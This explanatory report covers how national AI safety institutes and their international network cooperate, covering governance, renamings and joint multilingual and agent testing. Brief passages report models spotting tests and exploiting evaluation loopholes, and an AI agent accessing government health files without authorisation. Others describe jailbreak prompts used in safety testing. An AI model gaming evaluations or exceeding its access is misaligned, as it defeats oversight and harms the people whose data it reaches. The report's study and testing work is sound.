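# How AI safety institutes in different countries cooperate

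## What AI safety institutes do and why they began to work together

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies the risks they pose and advises its government on them. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. Less than a year later, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, the American one has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025, and the EU gives the work to a unit of its AI Office. Ten members now work together in the International Network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

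The British institute came first and heavily influenced the others. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on how to make them safe, and passing information between government, companies, academics and foreign partners. Institutes also use this work to give advice. In December 2025 the British institute published an overview of what leading models can do in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, based on two years of test results, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). CAISI, part of the US measurement agency NIST, writes guidance for people who test models. It asked the public to comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which testers would adopt voluntarily.

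### Limits on their powers

Most institutes cannot license a model, fine a company or block a release. The UK government wrote at the start that its institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not take responsibility for release decisions. If British testers find that an unreleased chatbot gives real help to someone who wants to make a nerve agent, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer still decides whether to release it. The testers also have no legal right to access the chatbot. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the missing right of access and the missing power to halt a deployment among ten gaps in the British system.

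The EU is the main exception. Its AI Office does much of what an institute does, but it also enforces the EU AI Act, a law with rules for advanced models, as the European think tank CFG noted in *The AI Safety Institute Network*.

People who study the institutes disagree about whether their lack of power hurts them. Araujo and colleagues argued that an institute that cannot punish anyone has the advantage of staying small, expert and out of political fights, while companies still have a reason to cooperate because governments may legislate if they refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, disagreed in July 2026 and called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary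 system that summer but declined to rule out legislation, as eWEEK reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### How the institutes test a model

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A simple one asks a model a few hundred graduate-level science questions and counts the right answers. Others test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or deceives the people who operate it. The UK government stressed that an evaluation is not a pass/fail exam. It gives officials and developers information, and they then have to decide what to do with it.

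The score depends a good deal on how testers handle the model. A model might solve 40% of a set of chemistry problems when it receives only the bare question, and 70% when testers let it work step by step, give it a calculator and allow several attempts. Testers close this gap through *elicitation*, the prompting, tooling and tuning that bring out a model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that poor elicitation leads testers to underestimate a model. It also warns of the reverse error, tuning methods so closely to one set of questions that the result holds nowhere else.

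Testers then have to mark the answers. A short script can mark multiple-choice questions. For free text, testers increasingly use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades each answer using the question and a marking scheme. It is quick and can grade thousands of answers by the same criteria, but it can also make consistent errors, so the International Network's guide tells testers to check a sample of its grades against human grades. The guide also warns that once testers decide to automate the marking, they tend to drift towards questions that a machine can mark easily and away from what they set out to measure.

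Tests are harder to build for *AI agents*, which plan, use tools and carry out tasks over several steps. An agent with access to a company's email might find an unpaid invoice, write to the supplier and file the reply. To test it, evaluators need a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment where it can do no damage), and they must check the steps it took as well as the result.

*Pre-deployment testing* means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. Testing before release matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it. A company that hosts its own chatbot can correct it or take it offline, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. The Commons committee observed that Chinese developers release more and more of their models this way.

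*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A good test result before release is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may look, and an institute that tests alone has few ways of knowing when its tests have failed in this way.

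### From Bletchley to Seoul

The institutes grew out of a summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and resolved to support an international network of scientific research on the most capable models. The declaration allowed for approaches to differ with national circumstances and laws, and it did not commit any country to founding an institute.

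The UK founded its AI safety institute by turning a taskforce, set up in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, into a permanent body. The US announced its own institute in the same month that the UK founded its one, with a much smaller budget of $10 million and about a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues. Japan followed in February 2024. The EU opened its AI Office early that year, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. Some of these bodies began to work in pairs before any common group existed. In April 2024, the EU and the US announced that the AI Office and the US institute would develop tools together, according to the Atlantic Council (2024).

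The Bletchley participants also agreed to a shared report on the state of the science. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and the British institute provides much of its secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The list of nominating parties includes China but not the United States.

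The agreement that links the institutes themselves came at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). China, India and Brazil, all present at Bletchley, are not among the eleven. The signatories expressed an ambition to build an international network. They wanted their technical methods to show "complementarity and interoperability", which in practice means that one institute can make use of another's tests and results. They also listed steps that might lead there:

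- sharing information about models, including what they can do and where they fail
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or creating them together
- setting up shared technical resources

The wording lets each government opt out of every item. The steps "may include" these things, and the most sensitive ones, sharing information about models and exchanging evaluations, apply only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The Statement is non-binding, so a signatory could keep every test result to itself without breaking any law. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), pointed out that the signatories had set no specific goals or mechanisms for working together. That is a fair criticism of the Statement as a plan, but the text did record what eleven governments thought an institute was for and what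 kinds of information one institute might reasonably ask of another.

### Four kinds of counterpart

A government that wants to cooperate has to find out who does this work on the other side, and the answer varies.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a testing laboratory within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It employs over 100 technical staff and runs its own evaluations. It also wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running tests, which several other national institutes now use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

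Japan set up its institute as a coordinating office within an agency of the economy ministry. It surveys the field, examines test methods and drafts standards. When Araujo and colleagues described it in 2024, it had said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on the work of institutes abroad.

In February 2025, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already profiled most of its members. The leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) established the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) by declaration on 26 October 2025. ASEAN chose a regional secretariat for it, an office that connects the bodies of several countries.

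An institute's form limits what it can offer its partners. A laboratory can exchange test results with another laboratory. A coordinating office mostly receives methods and passes them on to its own ministries and companies. A network or secretariat can commit its members only to what each of them agrees to.

### Reasons to share the work

The institutes deal with much the same models, because American and Chinese firms make most of the most advanced ones and people use them nearly everywhere. Without cooperation, a dozen institutes would run similar tests on the same few products. Countries that make no models need knowledge about AI safety as much as those that do. In October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argued that every nation needs a minimum of safety infrastructure whether it develops, borrows or buys its AI (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety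 standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*). Smaller institutes can also contribute what the large ones lack. Singapore's, for example, tests whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English.

Testing is also expensive. Each extra question and repeated run uses computing time, and agents need purpose-built environments. The International Network's guide advises testers to weigh thoroughness against budget. When one institute builds a good tool and gives it away, as the British institute did with Inspect, the others don't have to pay to build their own.

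The need to compare results is an even stronger reason to cooperate. Suppose two institutes test the same model's hacking skill, and one reports a success rate of 30% and the other 55%. The gap might come from the prompts, the number of attempts or the LLM judge, and an official who reads both reports cannot tell which. The International Network's guide recommends that testers always use the same scoring rules across models, but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Institutes that agree on such points in advance can compare their results.

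Finally, AI developed in one country can cause harm in another. In September 2026 Australian officials disclosed that in June an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had gained unauthorised access to files on a government health data portal, as Reuters reported in *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australia suffered the breach, but the United States had authority over the developer. Gill wanted regular sharing of information about such incidents and thought that ad hoc arrangements could not provide it.

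### Reasons to hold back

Secrecy makes cooperation harder, even between friendly countries. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks draw on knowledge that governments guard, so the UK government reserved the riskiest evaluations for states. Secrecy can matter for ordinary tests too, because a model that has seen the questions in training scores higher than it should. One remedy in the International Network's guide is to keep questions or answers private. But institutes have to share tests to compare results, and sharing a test with more institutes makes it more likely that the questions leak and the test stops working.

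Developers also have commercial reasons to limit how many outside bodies handle an unreleased model, because it is among the most valuable things a company owns and each additional body increases the risk of a leak. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that competition law and concerns about intellectual property restrict what firms can tell one another, and it hoped the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

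Rivalry between states has also affected the two founders. On 24 September 2026 Reuters, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model to the British institute. The same week, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" after the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for one set of global principles and standards.

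Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, though the institute had disclosed that no organisation outside the US could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Narayan announced that British scientists were testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", he added, as quoted in The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

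The episode weakens the argument that institutes don't need legal powers because companies fear legislation. That fear may influence a company, but in September the obstacle was the White House, and the threat of a British law gave it no reason to change its mind. A law of the kind the Ada Lovelace Institute wants could still make release in Britain conditional on a British test, but it could not make the US government let the model leave the United States early.

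## The International Network and the removal of "safety" from its name

The US and UK governments, which clashed over access to new models in September 2026, have both led the International Network, the US as its first chair and the UK as its coordinator since December 2025. They launched it with eight other members in San Francisco in November 2024. About a year later, the members removed "safety" from its name, as the US and the UK had already done with their own institutes. People still disagree about whether this changed the network's purpose.

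### The San Francisco agreement

The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. All except Kenya had signed the Seoul Statement six months earlier. Germany and Italy had also signed it but did not join as individual members.

In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the members described themselves as technical bodies that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". They chose four areas to work on first:

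- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, including sharing the most relevant results
- testing, where they wanted common best practices and might run joint testing exercises or share results from national evaluations
- guidance, for example on how to interpret the results of a test
- inclusion, meaning that they would share information and technical tools with countries in every region and at every level of development

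They attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to all four, much as the Seoul signatories had done with their most sensitive items.

In the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder (drawing on people from industry, research and civil society), iterative and reproducible. The EU's AI Office coordinated the text with the UK, according to the European Commission.

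Several of these are ordinary good research practice, but "actionable" was more demanding. The members suggested that whoever assesses a model could set a risk tolerance in advance and link each level of risk to particular precautions. For instance, an institute might decide before testing that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a nerve agent. "Iterative" meant repeating the assessment during development and continuing to monitor the model after release. But the members did not agree on any tolerance level, and each remained free to run and apply risk assessments in its own way.

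They also announced funding to support an agenda on synthetic content, which is text, images, audio or video that AI generates. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* put the total at more than $11 million. The concerns included child sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation. The donors did not set up a common fund. The US offered $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, but this was for work on responsible AI more broadly in USAID's partner countries, including work on synthetic content. Australia offered about $1.4 million a year through its national science agency, and South Korea offered $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute. Two philanthropies and the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers support, promised another $4.25 million. These sums add up to $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Australian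 and Korean money.

The American hosts presented safety as good for business. "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption", said the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, quoted in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). National security was already part of the American plan. At the gathering, the US announced a taskforce under its institute, with members from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, to test models for military and security risks and to keep the country's lead in AI. Jackson also noted that Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, had vowed to repeal the executive order that set the American institute's priorities.

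### How the group decides

The mission statement has no voting rule, budget or procedure for admitting members. NIST wrote at the launch that, at their San Francisco meeting, members would discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. The think tank IAPS had raised these issues in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, including whether the group should have a secretariat, working groups and joint funding.

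The members seem to work by consensus, publishing what everyone accepts and listing the rest as open questions. For example, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, participants at the December 2025 meeting in San Diego agreed that templates for evaluation reports could be useful, but recorded a disagreement about how flexible the templates should be.

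The Network cannot make a member run a test, hand over a result or follow the guidance. It also has no authority over developers, whom it reaches through its members, and some members have little authority themselves. The British institute relies on the goodwill of the companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out. Both governments in the September dispute over British testing belonged to the Network, and nothing in its mission statement prevented the dispute.

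### The Paris summit and two new names

The Network met for the second time at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. NIST had hoped that the members would present a common view on synthetic content there, and had planned a broader joint test in the months before. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) recorded attending the Network's meeting but did not report any outcome. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the American institute, which had become the Network's chair three months earlier, had no place at the summit.

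The summit's declaration divided the Network's members. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists sixty signatories, including China, India and eight of the ten Network members. The US and the UK did not sign. Most of the declaration concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and fair markets. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives it uses to describe what AI should be, and one short paragraph on trust and safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

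The two governments had different reasons to refuse. Reuters reported that the US did not immediately explain its decision. But Vice President JD Vance had told the delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry and that growth should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also warned them against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as quoted by DW. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to tell exactly what the government objected to. The declaration has nothing on weapons or cyberattacks, which fits the complaint about security.

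Three days after the summit, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

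Critics pointed out that this was not quite true. Birtwistle told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government was abandoning work on harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had included bias and misinformation in its task. But the government did not reduce the institute's work to crime and terrorism. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country should not ignore this.

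In late May, Axios reported that the Trump administration was about to rename the American institute the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership". An early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities, including its international work, largely unchanged. Days later, in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the center "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". CIO Dive reported that Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

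CAISI became the main government contact for companies that want their commercial models tested, according to NIST (2025). It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). A year later, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium and shifted the consortium's focus to innovation and adoption, The National (2026) reported.

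Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the American renaming marked a real change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries. Lutnick's list only partly supports this, because weapons and cyber risks stayed on it. The word "demonstrable" may matter more, because testers can show today that a model finds security holes, but it is much harder to show in advance that a future system will escape its operators' control. Kyle had made a point of keeping that second kind of risk.

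After these changes, the British and American institutes both tested for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and neither was meant to work on bias. But they differed on how seriously to take risks that nobody had yet observed, and on whether their work was meant to protect the public or to help the AI industry win.

### From Vancouver to the new name

The Network continued its work after the US renamed its institute. In July 2025 the Network's directors met in Vancouver, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and the US took part. The members published a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on managing the risks of AI-generated content. They also published the results of their third joint testing exercise, which covered AI agents. Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity.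 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described the group's mission as helping governments understand risks and suggesting solutions "to minimise harm".

The new name came out of the San Diego meeting in December 2025, which CAISI hosted alongside another research conference. Hersey and Yoo (2025) saw a draft document that explained the removal of "safety" as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. A day later the UK government announced that the group was now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and that the UK would be its Network Coordinator. The government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). It said only that, as coordinator, the UK would help shape the group's work on measuring AI.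 The UK had some relevant experience, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that it had often helped other governments set up their institutes.

The announcement differs considerably from the previous year's mission statement and does not contain the words "risk" or "harm". Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of trust, which the government said was vital for adoption, jobs and new business. Raimondo had made the same connection in San Francisco, but with safety as the first step.

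The meeting's technical results came out in February 2026 as eight points of consensus on evaluations, along with the open questions. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credited CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute.

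The members planned to meet again that month at the India AI Impact Summit to compare lessons, try their methods on real uses and agree on priorities. That meeting did not lead to immediate guidance. The summit was mostly about development. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) listed seven themes in its declaration. One was the trustworthiness of AI systems, and the others included skills, access and energy efficiency.

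The members completed their first guidance document in time for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the questions left open in February, and the group chose testing AI agents as its next subject, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Seoul meeting appears to be the Network's latest as of early December 2026.

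### Did the purpose change?

According to the official account, the new name simply describes work that every member can support. Members can agree on how to run a test, but they will not easily agree on which risks are unacceptable, because the US wants to counter authoritarian influence and the EU enforces a law on advanced models.

Much of the record supports this account. All ten members stayed, the American institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST wrote that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. Measurement was also a large part of the group's earlier work. Its first joint test, in 2024, was about how small differences in method change a score. It is less clear that the members had to change the name to keep the US in the Network. American officials came to Vancouver a month after their own institute had dropped "safety" from its name, when the Network still had the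 word in its title. They might have left later if the name had stayed, but no member has said so in public.

Others see the new name as the loss of a shared commitment to reduce harm. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) mentions the removal in its headline. Carvao's argument that institutions show their purpose through the names they choose applies to the Network as much as to CAISI.

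The risk statement of 2024 and the consensus of 2026 both include transparency and reproducibility. Only the 2024 statement includes monitoring models after release and ideas that link a test to a decision, such as setting a risk tolerance in advance. This is partly because the 2026 text is about evaluation, which is only one input to a risk assessment. But in 2024 the members had committed to building a shared scientific basis for assessing risk. The guidance that followed covers how to choose benchmarks, compare scores, elicit capabilities and run tests. It helps testers get more reliable scores, but it doesn't help them decide whether a score is alarming.

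The San Diego participants even left open whether an evaluation should start from a *risk model*, an account of how the ability under test could lead to harm in the real world. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, for example, a risk model would cover who might use that skill, against which hospital or power company, and what else the attacker would need. The participants had a reason for doubt, since many tests, such as public benchmarks of general ability, are not about risk. But an institute whose stated aim was to minimise harm would still have had a strong reason to require a risk model for its most important tests.

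Individual members have continued to address harm. Singapore's paper for the Seoul meeting recommends identifying the relevant risks before building a test. Canada's discusses how to be open about methods while withholding data that could help someone make a weapon or attack a network. However, these papers were published under their authors' names and do not bind the group.

Members have also addressed AI harms in other forums. In September 2026 Australia, Canada, Singapore and the EU were among 21 parties that called for measures to control frontier AI models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Norway and Finland, which are not in the Network, led the call, and the UK did not sign it. In October the UK and Canada agreed to exchange information on emerging risks and to use Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports, according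 to the text published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). In November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together governments and seven companies in a call for independent assessments that include loss of control. The British and Japanese prime ministers offered the expertise of their national institutes, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

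The renaming probably changed the group's daily work less than its critics feared. The more serious loss is that its members no longer give a shared reason for their measurements. NIST cites American interests, the British government cites trust and adoption, and members that want controls on dangerous models have looked for partners elsewhere.

### Who is outside

China and India both signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations but are not members of the network. It has no members in Latin America or the Middle East. Kenya is the only African member and Singapore the only one in Southeast Asia. Kenya's participation is uncertain, since it is not on Australia's list of those present in Vancouver.

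Nobody has published rules for joining the network. In 2024, NIST called the ten members "initial members", which suggested that more would join, and scientists from other governments attended the San Francisco meeting as guests. The membership was the same in July 2026.

Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave one reason for a small membership when he told Parliament in February 2025 that keeping the lead in AI depended on "the democratic world rallying together". But democracy does not explain the actual membership, because India is a democracy outside the Network, while Chatham House counts Singapore, a founding member, as a non-democracy. Rivalry is a better explanation, at least for China's absence. The US wants the Network to counter authoritarian influence, and CAISI examines adversaries' AI systems, so it is hard to see the US accepting a Chinese institute as a fellow member.

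There are also practical objections to adding members. The ten members already find it hard to agree on what to share, and each addition would slow consensus and make leaks more likely. A country without its own testing body would also have little to contribute to technical work, although Japan's institute began mainly as a coordinator and nobody treated that as an obstacle.

One argument for admitting more countries is that they could improve the tests. The members agree that a model's safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, and people who live with those languages are better placed to find the gaps. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposed linking the institutes to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI so that more of the world has a say in what the institutes measure.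 The panel's 40 researchers come from every region.

Countries left out may also build their own institutions. In October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and the organisation AICE Africa opened a centre that plans to set up an African testing laboratory to reduce reliance on foreign assessments (The Standard, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). China aims to build a whole alternative structure for AI governance, according to Brookings (2026).

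IAPS raised the possibility of including China in a tiered group. An inner tier could keep tests involving weapons and cyberattacks, while an outer tier could work on methods that anyone may see. The renaming makes this arrangement easier to defend than it was in 2024. Secrecy is the best argument for a small group, but the San Diego participants thought it mattered less for ordinary abilities and public benchmarks. The Network now publishes guidance on that kind of testing. A Brazilian or Indian laboratory can already follow the guidance but has no vote on the contents of the next edition.

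## The joint tests of AI models in many languages and of AI agents

Members of the International Network began testing a model together in October 2024, the month before the group's first meeting. They have published three joint testing exercises: a pilot on one model in November 2024, a test of two models in ten languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The total was still three in November 2026, when *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role. South Korea and Singapore have also published a smaller exercise of their own.

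In all the joint tests, the members cared more about the testing method than about the models. They wanted to know whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same test and, when they don't, why.

### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, with input from the other members. Their specialists met every week and wrote down each choice they made about settings and prompts. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers:

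- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words
- SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage cannot answer, to see whether a model makes something up
- MMMLU, which tests a model in fourteen languages

According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members accepted that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. That didn't matter much, because the members' aim was to test their own procedures.

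| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | no examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | no examples, basic instructions |
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5% | four examples, basic instructions |

The three teams thought they were running the same test on the maths problems. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. The model still scored more than six points lower in Singapore's test than in the US one.

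Without the other two results, Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its first score. The teams then swapped code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could write and the way a script extracted the final answer from that text. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if it reaches the limit before stating its answer, or if the script searches the wrong part of the text. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

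The gap on the reading test came from deliberate differences in how the teams prompted the model, not from a bug. The Americans had spent extra time refining their instructions for this test. Their F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the model answered was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave), was more than nine points higher than the British one. The British score reflects how the model responds to a plain request, while the American score is closer to its best performance. The members found that they understood the model better when they reported the spread of scores across prompting methods.

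Only the US ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given it worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. In a discussion afterwards, members suggested writing the examples in each language with the help of native speakers. They also proposed that institutes record their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results.

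### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in another language, such as Kiswahili. Singapore and Japan led this work, and the UK ran a smaller part on cybersecurity. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members took 699 English prompts from three existing benchmarks and produced over 6,000 new translations. Of the 699 prompts, 251 were on jailbreaking (attempts to make a model drop its rules), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some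 of the prompts were harmless.

Singapore ran all the tests. A third model, the LLM judge, graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then graded the same answers, and their grade stood when it differed from the judge's. An answer counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm, so a model could pass without refusing.

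On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which was which, so the public cannot tell which company had the weaker safeguards. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, one model did about 14% worse in English than in its best other language.

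The judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the highest rate, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The disagreements most often arose when the model gave a warning and then the harmful help anyway, and the judge accepted the warning as good enough.

The national teams found other problems that an overall score would have hidden:

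- A translation could change the request. The Malay version of one prompt used the neutral word "copy" where the English had "forge".
- The law could differ. One prompt treated a poem by T.S. Eliot as protected by copyright, but the Canadian team was grading for people in Canada, where the copyright ran out in 2016.
- The judge could be biased. It marked a story as unacceptable in Farsi, with an Afghan hero, and accepted the equivalent English story with a Western hero.
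- Models often answered in the wrong language. One replied to half of the Cantonese prompts in English and to most of the others in Mandarin.
- People disagreed with each other too. Four Korean reviewers differed on several answers, and one reviewer sometimes gave the same answer a different grade on a second reading.

A ranking of languages by safety would be unreliable given these findings, and Vij and colleagues called their results indicative. Most languages had only a few graders, and the Telugu and Farsi analyses relied on one person each. The exercise was more useful for showing how much a testing team misses when none of its members speak the language.

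For the cybersecurity part, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark that France had developed internally. Japan and South Korea translated material to see whether the model's hacking skill changed with the language. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand, which made the results faster to review, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). That summary of lessons gave no cybersecurity scores.

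### A worked example: the Japanese results

Japan's institute published enough detail for readers to recalculate its scores. It took 400 of the prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property and the two kinds of crime, and collected one answer to each from each model. A human and the judge sorted every answer into one of three groups. The counts for the first model, which the Japanese team called Model 1, were as follows.

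| | Human: acceptable refusal | Human: acceptable, no refusal | Human: unacceptable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: acceptable refusal | 67 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Judge: acceptable, no refusal | 85 | 167 | 40 | 292 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 152 | 167 | 81 | 400 |

The *acceptability rate* is the share of answers that are acceptable. The humans accepted 152 + 167 = 319 of the 400 answers, or 80%, while the judge accepted 67 + 292 = 359, or 90%. Using the judge alone would have raised the rate by ten percentage points and made the model look safer.

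The *discrepancy rate* is the share of answers on which judge and human disagree, and it depends on what counts as a disagreement. In 40 cases (10%), they differed on whether the answer was acceptable. In 85 more, they agreed the answer was acceptable but differed on whether it was a refusal, which brings the total to 31%. Vij and colleagues reported 18.9% for Japanese, which matches neither number because it also covers the other prompts.

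Model 2 had a much lower discrepancy rate on acceptability, with 19 disagreements in 400 answers, or just under 5%. But the judge caught only 11 of the 30 answers from this model that humans had found unacceptable, compared with 41 of 81 from Model 1. A discrepancy rate can be low simply because the model gave few bad answers, even if the judge misses most of them.

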